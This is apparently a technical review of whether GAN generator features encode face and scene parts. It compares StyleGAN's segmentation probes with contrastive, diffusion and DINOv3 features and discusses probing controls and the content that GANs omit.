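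The generator drew walls and windows where the trees disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggest that it had already computed the parts of the building behind the trees. The later layers may instead have filled the gap using the features around it, with no hidden wall encoded beforehand.

### Ten labelled faces and six training tasks

Tritrong and colleagues compared StyleGAN2's features with those of networks trained for five other tasks. These networks learned from 160,000 portraits:

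- A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it.
- A jigsaw network receives nine shuffled pieces of a photograph and predicts how they were shuffled.
- Three image-to-image networks add colour to a grey picture, draw its edges, or smooth it while preserving the edges.

For each set of features, a small segmentation network then learned ten face classes from a few labelled portraits. The scores are weighted IoU:

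| Training task | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating faces (StyleGAN2) | 77.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Edge detection | 48.9 | 67.2 | 70.3 |
| Colorization | 49.1 | 55.5 | 66.1 |
| VAE | 51.6 | 58.4 | 65.5 |
| Jigsaw | 41.6 | 54.9 | 60.4 |
| Smoothing | 29.2 | 45.3 | 54.5 |

StyleGAN2's features score higher with one label than any other network's features do with ten, even though only StyleGAN2 needs GAN inversion. The other networks' failures often make sense given their tasks. Colorization gives a network no reason to distinguish a nose from the surrounding skin, and the colorization network's features missed the outline of the nose. The VAE came second when the only parts were eyes, mouth and nose, but did much worse with ten classes, mainly because of hair.

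The image-to-image networks are also GANs, so adversarial training alone can't explain StyleGAN2's lead. StyleGAN2 differs from them in that it has to create the whole face, whereas a colorization network receives the layout as input and only has to add color.

These were weak baselines by 2021. *GANORCON* (Saha, Cheng and Maji, 2021) describes jigsaw puzzles and colorization as early tasks and contrastive learning as the leading technique, but Tritrong and colleagues didn't include a contrastive network in their comparison.

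### Replacing the GAN with a contrastive network

Saha and colleagues filled this gap by following DatasetGAN's procedure with a contrastive network in place of StyleGAN. They used a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and a contrastive method called MoCo. Leaving out a scaling constant, the loss for a photograph x is

loss = −log( exp(f(x) · f(x⁺)) / Σᵢ exp(f(x) · f(xᵢ)) )

Here f(x) is the network's feature vector for the whole image, x⁺ is an altered copy of the same photograph, and the sum covers x⁺ and altered copies of other photographs. Suppose there are two other photographs. If the dot product of f(x) is 2 with the feature vector of x⁺ and 0 with those of the other two copies, the loss is −log(e²/(e² + 2)), or about 0.24. If all three products are equal, they don't distinguish x⁺ from the other copies, and the loss rises to log 3, or about 1.10.

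The alterations include cropping, flipping, blurring and changes of colour, so the loss favours features that don't depend on exact position and colour. That alone should make the network about as unsuitable for segmentation as a classifier. But the network also has to tell one face from thousands of others, which probably requires more detail than a class label does.

Saha and colleagues stacked the contrastive network's feature maps into a vector of 3,840 numbers for each pixel. They trained two kinds of segmenter on these vectors, a per-pixel classifier similar to DatasetGAN's and a convolutional network that also uses neighbouring positions. Most of the labelled training images were generated images from DatasetGAN, such as 16 faces, while the test images were photographs.

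In the "direct" results, StyleGAN's per-pixel classifier segmented a photograph through GAN inversion, while the contrastive network's segmenter worked on the photograph itself. The "distilled" results are the scores of a DeepLabV3 student trained on 10,000 automatically labelled images, which were generated images for StyleGAN and photographs for the contrastive network's faces.

| Test | StyleGAN, per-pixel: direct / distilled | Contrastive, per-pixel: direct / distilled | Contrastive, convolutional: direct / distilled |
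|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 34 classes | 43.0 / 53.7 | 51.6 / 53.4 | 54.1 / 54.1 |
| Faces, 8 classes | 63.3 / 69.7 | 68.7 / 70.5 | 69.9 / 69.8 |
| Cars, 20 classes | 51.5 / 68.4 | 61.4 / 67.9 | 64.5 / 69.6 |
| Cats, 16 classes | 15.9 / 30.8 | 29.0 / 30.5 | 30.2 / 31.0 |
| Faces, 34 classes, weighted IoU | 75.7 / 79.6 | 77.8 / 79.5 | 80.4 / 82.4 |
| Faces, 10 classes, weighted IoU | 76.2 / 75.1 | 75.1 / 77.4 | 76.8 / 78.1 |

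The first four rows are mIoU. The last row follows Tritrong and colleagues' setup, with StyleGAN2 and ten labelled photographs.

With the same kind of classifier and after distillation, StyleGAN and the contrastive network are within a point of each other in each of the first four rows. With the convolutional segmenter, the contrastive network leads by only 0.1 to 1.2 points in those rows, although Saha and colleagues say the contrastive approach consistently outperforms GANs. The test sets had 10 to 50 images, and StyleGAN's score on cars had a standard deviation of 3.2 points. These results better support Saha and colleagues' other conclusion, that GANs offer no significant advantage.

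The last row is misleading because Saha and colleagues used a convolutional segmenter only with the contrastive features. Tritrong and colleagues' convolutional network scored 85.2 directly and 84.5 after distillation on these ten classes. Saha and colleagues used the same split of training and test portraits but reimplemented only the per-pixel version, and their best contrastive score was 78.1. Differences in implementation may account for some of the 7-point gap. Still, the claim that contrastive learning beats Tritrong and colleagues' method holds only for the weaker, per-pixel version.

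*GANORCON* also gives the wrong baseline scores for cats. It lists 30.15 for the semi-supervised baseline and 22.52 for transfer learning, but these are the scores for bedrooms in Zhang and colleagues' paper. The correct scores for cats are 24.85 and 21.58, so DatasetGAN leads the semi-supervised baseline on cats by about 6 points, not the 1 point that *GANORCON* suggests.

### How much of the gap comes from inversion

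The direct scores depend on the reconstruction as well as on StyleGAN's features. Judged by these scores alone, the features look much worse, by 5 to 13 points with the same kind of classifier.

The gains from distillation can be used to estimate how much inversion lowers StyleGAN's score. Distillation raises StyleGAN's score on the 34-class faces by 10.6 points and the contrastive network's by only 1.8. If distillation itself helps both about equally, inversion accounts for the remaining 8.9 points. The same calculation gives 4.6 points for the eight-class faces, 10.4 for cars and 13.5 for cats. These estimates are close to StyleGAN's deficits in the direct test, so inversion can account for nearly all of those deficits. The estimates are rough because the two students trained on different images.

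Running the inversion for longer didn't solve the problem. On the 34-class faces, StyleGAN scored 41.8 after 1,000 steps, 43.0 after 10,000 and 42.8 after 20,000. When Saha and colleagues shifted a portrait to the left, StyleGAN couldn't reproduce the shift and generated a face turned to the right, while the contrastive network's mask moved with the face. StyleGAN2 is easier to invert, and in the ten-class test its direct score is slightly higher than that of the contrastive network with a per-pixel classifier.

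A cleaner test would have both networks segment the same generated images, with masks drawn by people. The generator's exact features are available for these images, so inversion isn't needed. Saha and colleagues didn't run this test. The need for inversion is a drawback for anyone who wants to segment photographs, but it is weak evidence about what the generator has learned.

### One network with different training

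Saha and colleagues also provide a direct test of the idea that classification discards detail. They trained the same ResNet-50 in four ways, froze it and trained segmenters for the 34 face classes:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Per-pixel, mIoU | Convolutional, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 18.9 | 25.5 |
| Contrastive learning on ImageNet | 46.5 | 48.3 |
| Contrastive learning on FFHQ portraits | 50.2 | 51.3 |
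| Contrastive learning on CelebA portraits | 51.6 | 54.1 |

The first two networks have the same design and training photographs. Changing the task from classification to contrastive learning raised the score by 28 points with the per-pixel classifier, while changing the photographs from ImageNet to portraits added only another 4 or 5. ImageNet's labels cover things such as dog breeds and kinds of vehicle, and predicting them doesn't require a feature for eyelids.

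This result applies to frozen features. A classifier's weights can still be a good starting point for further training, as they were for *BigDatasetGAN*'s student. Outlining a whole dog is also much closer to what an ImageNet classifier learns than separating an upper eyelid from a lower one.

Generators therefore seem to have the expected advantage over classifiers for face parts. Contrastive networks share it, so a network can develop features for face parts without learning to generate faces.

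### Training time and training on generated images

Saha and colleagues estimate that their contrastive network trains about 7 times faster than StyleGAN and 11 times faster than StyleGAN2. StyleGAN took 272 hours on four V100 graphics processors, and the contrastive network took 178 hours on four slower 1080 Ti processors. These measured times differ by a factor of only 1.5, and the rest of the estimated 7-fold difference comes from a hardware adjustment they call crude. StyleGAN also learned to produce 1024×1024-pixel images, while the contrastive network worked with images that had a quarter as many pixels.

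The computation needed to train a GAN matters most for a new kind of object, when no pretrained GAN is available. Zhang and colleagues downloaded pretrained StyleGANs for cars, cats, faces and bedrooms, and trained only the bird model themselves. Even with a pretrained GAN, DatasetGAN takes about 13 hours to generate the dataset and train the student network, a step the contrastive network does not need.

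In another experiment, Saha and colleagues trained the contrastive network on StyleGAN's images instead of photographs. The mIoU fell from 51.6 to 38.7 on faces and from 61.4 to 42.7 on cars. The network also learned to match altered copies unusually early, reaching about 90% accuracy a quarter of the way through training. The researchers suggest that the generated images contain telltale flaws that make the matching too easy, or that StyleGAN doesn't reproduce the full variety of the photographs.

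This is direct evidence only about the images, not the features. But a generator's features can't help much with details the generator never produces, as DatasetGAN's missing bird legs showed.

### GANs, diffusion models and masked autoencoders

Baranchuk and colleagues tested a wider range of networks under similar conditions. Their diffusion model takes a photograph x₀ and adds random noise ε:

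xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The constant ᾱₜ sets the noise level and falls from near 1 towards 0 as t increases. The denoising network processes xₜ, and its feature maps provide the per-pixel vectors. Baranchuk and colleagues used five of its blocks at three low noise levels, which gives 8,448 numbers per pixel.

They compared these features with those of two networks trained without labels. SwAV, like MoCo, learns to match altered views of the same photograph. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to fill in missing patches of a photograph. Both were trained on the same datasets as the diffusion model. They also included two methods that use StyleGAN2 directly. "GAN inversion" uses the generator's features for a reconstruction of the photograph. "GAN encoder" uses the features of the network that estimates the latent code, so it doesn't depend on the reconstruction.

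Except for DatasetGAN, which needs a student, all the methods learned from labelled photographs with the same ensemble of ten per-pixel classifiers. The table gives the mIoU on photographs:

| Features | Bedrooms, 28 classes | Faces, 34 classes | Cats, 15 classes | Horses, 21 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN inversion | 13.9 | 51.7 | 21.4 | 17.7 |
| GAN encoder | 22.4 | 53.9 | 32.0 | 26.7 |
| DatasetGAN (student) | 31.3 | 57.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 |
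| SwAV | 42.4 | 56.9 | 45.1 | 54.0 |
| MAE | 45.0 | 58.8 | 52.4 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion model | 49.4 | 59.1 | 53.7 | 65.0 |

Scores on faces are close together, and DatasetGAN is about equal to SwAV. On horses, GAN inversion is 47 points behind the diffusion model. Most of that gap must come from bad reconstructions, because DatasetGAN uses the same kind of generator without inverting it and scores 28 points higher. DatasetGAN is still 20 points behind the diffusion model on horses and 18 behind on bedrooms.

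With ten labelled photographs, the diffusion features scored 38.2 on bedrooms, 42.0 on cats and 56.9 on horses. DatasetGAN scored lower in each category, even with 30 or 40 labelled images.

Baranchuk and colleagues suggest that SwAV trails the diffusion model because matching views can suppress fine detail. MAE's high scores fit this explanation, since filling in missing patches requires the network to represent their appearance. But the MAE was a large transformer with one feature vector for every 8×8 patch, while SwAV used a wide ResNet-50, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the training task.

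### Labels, images or features

DatasetGAN differs from the diffusion method in several ways at once. To separate them, Baranchuk and colleagues also trained the diffusion model's classifiers on GAN-generated images with hand-drawn masks, as DatasetGAN does:

| Features and labelled images | Bedrooms | Cats | Horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion features, photographs | 49.4 | 53.7 | 65.0 |
| Diffusion features, GAN images | 43.3 | 41.1 | 60.0 |
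| DatasetGAN, GAN images | 31.3 | 36.5 | 45.4 |

The diffusion features score 5 to 13 points lower when the labelled images are GAN samples instead of photographs. The drop is largest for cats, whose generated images are often distorted and hard to label. This may explain why two comparisons on cats disagree. SwAV, which learned from labelled photographs, beat DatasetGAN by almost 9 points here, but Saha and colleagues, whose contrastive network learned from labelled GAN images, found no difference between it and StyleGAN after distillation.

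DatasetGAN still trails the diffusion model by 5 to 15 points when both methods learn from labelled GAN images. Baranchuk and colleagues attribute this to better features in the diffusion model. They may well be right, but DatasetGAN's student also has to learn from tens of thousands of generated images, while the diffusion model segments photographs directly. Using a student lowers the score by less than 2 points when the images come from a diffusion model. The drop could be larger with a GAN, whose images of bedrooms and horses are less realistic.

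One could test this by having the diffusion model's classifiers label the GAN's images and training a second student on those labeled images. Both students would then be trained on the same images, so any difference in their scores would come from the masks.

GANs and diffusion models are similar in where the classes are easiest to read. The middle blocks of the diffusion model's decoder gave the best masks, as did the middle layers of StyleGAN2 with one label. Large objects were readable earlier in denoising than small ones, much as a GAN determines the layout before the details.

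### Dense features in 2025 and 2026

Later networks learned from far larger and more varied collections. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a transformer with 7 billion parameters on unlabelled images, about 300 times as many parameters as PGGAN has. They froze it and trained a linear classifier on its features, with one vector for every 16×16 patch of a photograph. They did the same with other large networks. The table gives the mIoU for some of them:

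| Network | Source of training signal | ADE20K | Cityscapes | PASCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images only | 55.9 | 81.1 | 86.6 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 49.5 | 75.6 | 83.1 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | Several other networks, including SAM | 53.0 | 78.4 | 85.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with text | 42.7 | 64.8 | 72.7 |

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) was trained on a large set of masks to outline whatever object a user points to. DINOv3 scores higher than AM-RADIOv2.5 without having learned from SAM or any other source of masks. The best complete system that Siméoni and colleagues built on frozen DINOv3 features scored 63.0 on ADE20K, and a linear classifier achieves most of that score.

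A model that is better at classifying images can be worse at segmenting them. SigLIP 2 classifies ImageNet photographs slightly more accurately than DINOv3 (89.1% against 88.4%) but scores 13 points lower on ADE20K segmentation. SigLIP 2 learns from captions, which describe the whole picture and usually don't depend on exactly where things are. Per-patch features can also deteriorate when a model is trained without text. Siméoni and colleagues found that this happened in large models during long training runs, and they had to add a special training phase to prevent it.

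DINOv3's 55.9 is close to the 53.9 that Xu and Zheng's linear probe scored on StyleGAN2's bedrooms, but the two scores come from very different tests. DINOv3's classifier labelled varied photographs with 150 classes, and people drew the reference masks, whereas Xu and Zheng's probe labelled bedrooms from a single generator, and another network produced the reference masks.

Work on diffusion features has also moved beyond models trained on a single kind of object. *Diffuse2Seg* (2026) uses these features to train a network that outlines objects of any kind without human masks, though it still trails SAM. After fine-tuning on 100 labelled images, *Diffuse2Seg* reached 93.5% of the average recall (the share of reference objects found) of a reference model trained on 100,000, compared with 90.7% for UnSAM, an earlier label-free method fine-tuned on the same 100 images. With 5,000 labelled images,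 *Diffuse2Seg* matched the reference model.

The tools used in medical imaging have changed in a similar way. The chest-scan study tested DatasetGAN, while *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) builds on DINOv3's features.

None of these newer studies compares GANs with other networks under matched conditions. Siméoni and colleagues tested segmentation with eight networks, none of them a GAN, and *Diffuse2Seg* compares its few-label results only with UnSAM's. Dai and colleagues' method, using one label, beats auto-shot using ten on cars and horses, but it combines two much larger networks trained on far more varied images. These results are a strong reason to prefer DINOv3 or a diffusion model for segmenting photographs today, but they don't show whether a GAN of the same size, trained on the same images, would have worse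 features.

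## What a generator has to represent, and what the probes leave unproved

Learning to generate images could be enough to produce features for face parts, though it isn't necessary, since contrastive networks have them too. There are good reasons to expect a generator's features to differ between hair and skin, or between a bed and the wall behind it, but they don't imply that a linear classifier can find the classes people have names for. A small experiment with meaningless shapes suggests that a face generator's features may identify points on the face rather than parts.

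### Misplaced parts look fake

Tritrong and colleagues hypothesize that a GAN has to learn an object's structure to generate it correctly. Training against the discriminator pushes the generator to learn this structure, because the discriminator can detect misplaced parts, such as an ear in the middle of a cheek.

The features should contain a trace of this because the generator uses convolutions. Its last few layers compute each position from a small patch of the grid. If they produce an ear at one position and hair at the next, the features around those positions must already differ.

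This shows only that the features differ wherever the generated image looks different. Blond hair also looks different from black hair, and a lit cheek from a shaded one. The training loss has no term that favours features shared by all hair and absent from all skin.

### Recolouring hair but not skin

StyleGAN's design suggests a more specific argument, which is an inference from the AdaIN formula and not an experimental finding. Let s and b be a channel's scale and bias, u its normalized value at a hair pixel and v its value at a skin pixel. The style turns these into su + b and sv + b. If a new style has scale s′ and bias b′, then

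change at the hair pixel − change at the skin pixel = (s′ − s)(u − v)

The biases cancel, so the new style affects hair and skin differently only in channels where u and v differ. If a channel has the value 2 on hair and 0 on skin, raising its scale from 1 to 3 changes the hair from 2 to 6 and leaves the skin at 0. If hair and skin had the same value in every channel of a layer, that layer's style could not recolour one without the other. StyleGAN generates both blond and black hair with similar skin, so some of its channels presumably differ between hair and skin.

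The argument doesn't extend to every part that probes can find. A nose usually changes colour along with the cheeks, yet Tritrong and colleagues' network with ten labels reached an IoU of 82.9 on noses. PGGAN has no styles, but the LSE still performs nearly as well as small nonlinear probes on its features.

### Colour as a linear readout

StyleGAN2 and the LSE both produce their output by summing linear readouts of the generator's feature maps. This similarity alone does not show that classes are easy to read linearly because colour is.

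A class need not be a linear function of colour. Suppose black hair has a brightness of 0.1, skin 0.5 and blond hair 0.9. A linear hair score based on brightness would have to be positive at 0.1 and 0.9 and negative at 0.5. But a linear function's value at 0.5 is the average of its values at 0.1 and 0.9, so the score would be positive there too. The features must therefore contain something besides colour that distinguishes hair from skin.

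The summed output might still help by connecting the features at every resolution directly to the picture, making each grid more likely to represent content at the place where it appears. It can't be the whole explanation, because PGGAN and StyleGAN lack it. Karras and colleagues trained generators both with and without the sum when they designed StyleGAN2, so training an LSE on each would show how much the sum matters.

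### Identical pictures from scrambled features

All of these arguments leave the same gap, because the training loss depends only on the finished image. Split a generator into an early part G₁ and a late part G₂, so that the image is G₂(G₁(z)). Now let φ be any reversible rearrangement of the features, and build a second generator:

new early part = φ(G₁(z)), new late part = G₂(φ⁻¹(features))

Suppose two generators are identical except that the early part of one rearranges its features, and its late part undoes the rearrangement before doing anything else. Both generators produce exactly the same images and get the same output from the discriminator, but their features can still differ greatly in how easy they are to read.

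For example, let φ rotate each feature vector around the origin by 180° · (r − 1), where r is its distance from the origin. Rotation doesn't change r, so the late part can compute the angle from r and undo the rotation.

| Pixel | Original features | Features after φ |
|---|---|---|
| Hair | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hair | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Skin | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Skin | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) |

A vertical line separates the original hair from the original skin. After φ, the order from left to right is hair, skin, hair, skin, and no straight line separates hair from skin.

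A real generator has a limited number of layers, and undoing a complicated φ would use up some of them. Because these layers consist largely of weighted sums, later layers can probably use a distinction most easily when it is in linear form. This plausibly explains the LSE's success, but the explanation depends on the architecture and gradient descent, not on the demand for realistic images. It also applies only to distinctions that help the generator draw the image, and some named classes, such as a cat's neck, may not help.

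### Training on shapes that mean nothing

An experiment by Tritrong and colleagues complicates the usual reading of these probes. They drew arbitrary shapes on one face, unrelated to any facial feature and without visible boundaries, and trained their few-label network to segment them as if they were parts. In their example pictures, the network finds the same regions on other people's faces and in other head poses, and it also handles regions that are stretched or turned out of view.

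They show only pictures and report no IoU. It is also unclear whether they used the per-pixel network or the convolutional one. A convolutional network with a wide window could locate a patch of cheek from its position relative to the eyes and mouth, so the features would need to carry less information. Even so, the result suggests that success on eyebrows may not depend on anything specific to eyebrows.

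A good alternative explanation is dense correspondence, a matching of each point on one face to the same point on another. A generator might have 100 channels, each active on one small patch of the face wherever that patch appears in the image. A linear probe could then read out any set of patches by giving their channels positive weights and the rest negative ones. "Eyebrows" is just one of 2¹⁰⁰ such sets. If the generator instead had one channel per named part, with a constant value across the whole part, no per-pixel probe could outline half a forehead.

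Both pictures predict good masks for eyebrows, but only correspondence predicts good masks for arbitrary shapes. The features could of course contain both kinds of information. Several experiments could help to separate them:

- Draw arbitrary shapes that match the named parts in size and complexity, mark the corresponding regions on many test faces, and compare the scores. If the features favour named parts, those should score higher or need fewer labels.
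- Compare the features of two nearby pixels on either side of the border between nose and cheek with those of two equally distant pixels within the cheek. A larger jump at the border would be evidence for parts, especially where the colour doesn't change.
- Repeat the test on bedrooms by outlining an arbitrary piece of wall. Two bedrooms have no natural point-by-point matching, so a network that relies on correspondence should fail.

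The results on bedrooms favour something closer to classes than to point correspondence. One bed may have two pillows and another five, so Xu and Zheng's probe can't find pillows by matching points between rooms. For faces, correspondence explains the probe results at least as well as named parts do. Collins and colleagues found clusters of face parts without using labels, but this is weaker evidence for classes because they chose the clustering that matched such parts.

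### Random labels as a control

Language model researchers have a standard way to check how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on the features of a language model called ELMo to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then replaced the real labels with random ones, giving each distinct word the same tag in every sentence, so "cat" might always be a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing the tag for each word.

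They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raises accuracy on the real labels by only a tenth of a point, but on the random labels by more than 21 points. In a second task, predicting which word in a sentence another word depends on, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on random labels than on real ones. Hewitt and Liang recommend caution with such probes. The same caution is a reason to trust the LSE more than DatasetGAN's nonlinear classifiers as evidence about features.

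Tritrong and colleagues' arbitrary shapes work much like a control task, because the shape is random but stays at the same place on the face. If the probe finds them as accurately as eyebrows, its selectivity for eyebrows is close to zero. The probe itself wouldn't explain that accuracy, since it was trained on only one labelled face and couldn't have memorized anything about the others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) similarly questions the assumption, behind control tasks in general, that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its probing method scored 74.5% on random word labels, which would make it the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

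*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the length of the shortest description of the labels given the features. This length depends on how hard the labels are to learn as well as on the final accuracy. The few-label scores for GANs are a rough version of the same idea.

### Controls that the GAN studies lack

Memorization is less of a concern when probing generators than when probing word representations, because most words in a test set also occur in training, while a test image consists of new pixels. The more serious concerns are that a probe could exploit the fixed layout of portraits and that an untrained network might give some of the same result. Tritrong and colleagues report no controls for either, and the other GAN probing studies seem to lack them too.

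The simplest control for layout ignores the features and always predicts the most common class at each location in the frame. If 70 out of 100 portraits have hair at some location, the control is right 70% of the time there. A probe that is right 95% of the time there would get the other 25 percentage points from information about the particular image.

Shuffling the labels is a similar control that keeps the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for language models, shuffling labels only among features from the same position in a chain of reasoning. All 50 of its main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels instead. On a bracket-matching task, accuracy fell from 100% to about 24%, which matches guessing from position alone.

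For portraits, the equivalent would be to train the LSE with each image paired with another image's mask. The probe could then learn little more than the average face. Its score would probably be substantial for aligned portraits and much lower for bedrooms. Subtracting this score from the normal one would show how much the features add.

An untrained generator is harder to use as a control, because its images contain no objects to label. One option is to give the same latent codes to a trained and an untrained generator, then test whether the untrained one's features predict the trained one's masks. Another is to keep the trained early layers and randomize only the later ones, which would show how much the later layers' training contributes to the masks.

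Diffusion models avoid the problem because they can take a labelled photograph as input. Chen and colleagues' probes lost most of their accuracy on a copy of Stable Diffusion with random weights. In *Geometry Without Coordinates* (2026), which studies diffusion features for 3D laser scans, briefly trained probes reached an mIoU of 0.36 to 0.65 on real features and about 0.08 on random noise with the same number of channels. Those probes were trained and tested on the same sample, so the comparison shows how easily they can fit the labels, not how well they generalize. Neither result shows how probes would perform on a GAN with random weights.

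### Depth, surface direction and lighting

Regions aren't the only information in a generator's features. Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, made a bedroom generator draw several other kinds of map:

- depth, the distance of each point from the camera
- normals, the direction in which each surface faces
- albedo, the colour of a surface without the effects of lighting
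- shading, the light that falls on it

They searched for one fixed offset d for each kind of map, so that adding d to the latent codes of any bedroom turns the picture into that map of the same room. The generator's weights don't change. The search compares the generator's output with the predictions of existing networks, usually for about 2,000 scenes, although 200 were often enough. The search takes less than two minutes.

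A style is a linear function of the latent code plus a constant, so adding a fixed offset to the code changes a given channel's scale by the same amount in every image. One such offset is apparently enough to make the generator produce a depth map of a bedroom, or a mask of its pillows, instead of the bedroom itself. This is more direct evidence than a probe provides, because the generator's own layers produce the map without a separate decoder. It shows that these layers can use the information, but not that they do so when generating an ordinary image.

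The table compares the maps with those of other networks. A further network supplied the reference in each row.

| Map | Measure | StyleGAN | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Error (lower is better) | 0.102 | 0.124 to 0.139 |
| Normals | Error (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.050 to 0.051 |
| Masks of five kinds of object | mIoU (higher is better) | 82.0 | 87.7 |

StyleGAN's lead on depth is less impressive than it looks, because Bhattad and colleagues fitted the offset to the same network that supplied the reference. The mask scores probably average the IoU of the object with that of its background. If so, the mIoU of 71.9 and pixel accuracy of 99.3% for lamps imply an IoU of only about 45 for the lamps themselves.

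Albedo and shading allow a more independent check, because multiplying them should give the original image. Bhattad and colleagues searched separately for the offset that produces each, yet the product of the two matched the image more closely than the product from the network that had guided the search. The generator's surface normals also changed less under new lighting than those of other networks, which shifted by 8 degrees on average.

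They tested whether an offset could produce any transformation at all by searching for one that swaps the left and right halves of the picture, and found none. This is a weak control because a swap has to move everything in the picture, while depth maps and masks leave every object in place. A style acts on all positions alike, so one would expect the search to fail anyway. A better control would be an arbitrary recolouring that also leaves objects in place, such as a mask of one of Tritrong and colleagues' meaningless shapes.

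Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, extended the search for such maps to several kinds of generator. Using a technique called LoRA, they added a small low-rank matrix to the weights of certain layers and trained only that matrix. In StyleGAN2, they added it to the layers that compute the styles, and it amounts to 0.57% of the network's parameters. The table gives their results on faces, again judged against the output of existing networks. FID is the Fréchet inception distance.

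| Face generator | FID | Normals, mean error | Depth within a factor of 1.25 | Albedo error | Shading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | 9.6 | 20.0° | 62% | 0.035 | 0.0106 |
| StyleGAN2 | 3.62 | 16.9° | 91% | 0.028 | 0.0110 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.19 | 15.3° | 94% | 0.029 | 0.0125 |

Du and colleagues conclude that better generators give more accurate maps. Their results support this for normals and depth, but shading error rises as the generators improve. They also compare only three generators, which differ in design, so the results are weak evidence for a general trend. Their control with random weights failed to recover normals, as expected, but it used a diffusion model rather than a GAN.

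A probe could also use these maps to find a class that the generator doesn't represent as such. Let n be the upward component of a surface's normal, which is 1 for floors, 0 for walls and −1 for ceilings. A probe with the scores n for floor, ½ for wall and −n for ceiling labels all three correctly. The features would seem to contain these classes, even though they contained only the direction of each surface. A real probe would need more information, because beds face upwards too, but depth and albedo could supply some of it.

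Bhattad and colleagues speculate that StyleGAN represents such properties because they efficiently summarize what is needed to draw a scene. They also wonder whether a more flexible generator might not need them.

### Objects that generators leave out

The argument from the discriminator applies only to objects that the generator draws. The generator can also avoid misplacing people by never drawing them.

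Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for such omissions. They segmented 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training photographs into 336 classes, then compared the average area of each class. To summarize the differences, they computed a Fréchet distance from the means μ and covariances Σ of these areas:

distance = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½)

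The subscripts g and t stand for generated and training images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, an older GAN, 85.2 for PGGAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. The distance between two random samples of real bedrooms was 5.57, so StyleGAN came fairly close to the real mixture of objects, but it still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. PGGAN's bedrooms also lacked cushions, carpets and lamps, and its churches lacked people, cars and fences.

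"Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate" examines what happens to missing objects by trying to reproduce real photographs with only the later layers of PGGAN. These layers can produce every image the full generator can, and more, so anything they can't draw is also beyond the full generator. The method reproduced PGGAN's own images almost perfectly. With photographs of churches, it left out large human figures entirely instead of drawing them badly. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. The search could have missed a better reconstruction, but its accuracy on generated images makes that an unlikely explanation for the missing people.

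One proposed reason is that GAN training may approximately minimize the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ q log(q/p)

where q is the share of generated images of each kind and p is the share of photographs. Suppose 10% of portraits include a hat and the generator never draws one. The bareheaded portraits contribute log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, and the missing hats contribute nothing. If the generator instead devoted 10% of its images to something that never occurs in photographs, the penalty would be infinite. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) lists this as one of several possible causes of missing content, along with discriminators that are too small to detect it.

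Rarity alone doesn't explain the omissions. Bau and colleagues point out that the church generator leaves out people more than fountains, even though fountains are less common in the photographs. But rarity may explain some of the LSE's failures. On StyleGAN2's churches, the LSE did badly on people and cars, two of the classes that PGGAN leaves out. If StyleGAN2 also generates few of them, the probe had few examples to learn from, and its low score is almost no evidence of how the features represent a person.

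### Newer GANs and broader image collections

Most of this evidence comes from generators designed between 2017 and 2020 and trained on one kind of image. StyleGAN-XL, from 2022, is the newest GAN that Du and colleagues tested, and they tried it on both faces and ImageNet. On ImageNet, the mean error for normals rose from 15 to 24 degrees, and the share of pixels with roughly correct depth fell from 94% to 38%. They judged that none of the four maps could be recovered, and blame the generator's unrealistic images. (For shading, that judgement must rest on the pictures, since the measured error was slightly lower than on faces.)

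GANs trained on varied images can still have useful features. BigGAN, for example, was also trained on ImageNet and can yield decent masks of the main object. But finding an object's parts or its depth is much harder, and the success on faces doesn't carry over to every image collection.

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) introduced R3GAN, which replaces many special techniques common in earlier GANs with a more stable training loss and a modern architecture. Such a generator would be a good test of the arguments from StyleGAN's design. If masks are just as easy to read from a network without per-channel styles or a summed output, those design choices can't be the main reason masks are easy to read from StyleGAN.

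Nobody appears to have published a segmentation probe of R3GAN's features. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) trains it on about 3,600 images of human embryos, but measures only the quality of the generated images. Du and colleagues say GigaGAN, a large text-to-image GAN from 2023, matches diffusion models in image quality, but they didn't test it. GigaGAN would be especially useful to probe because it could show whether StyleGAN-XL's failure on ImageNet came from the variety of ImageNet's images or from the poor quality of the images StyleGAN-XL generated.
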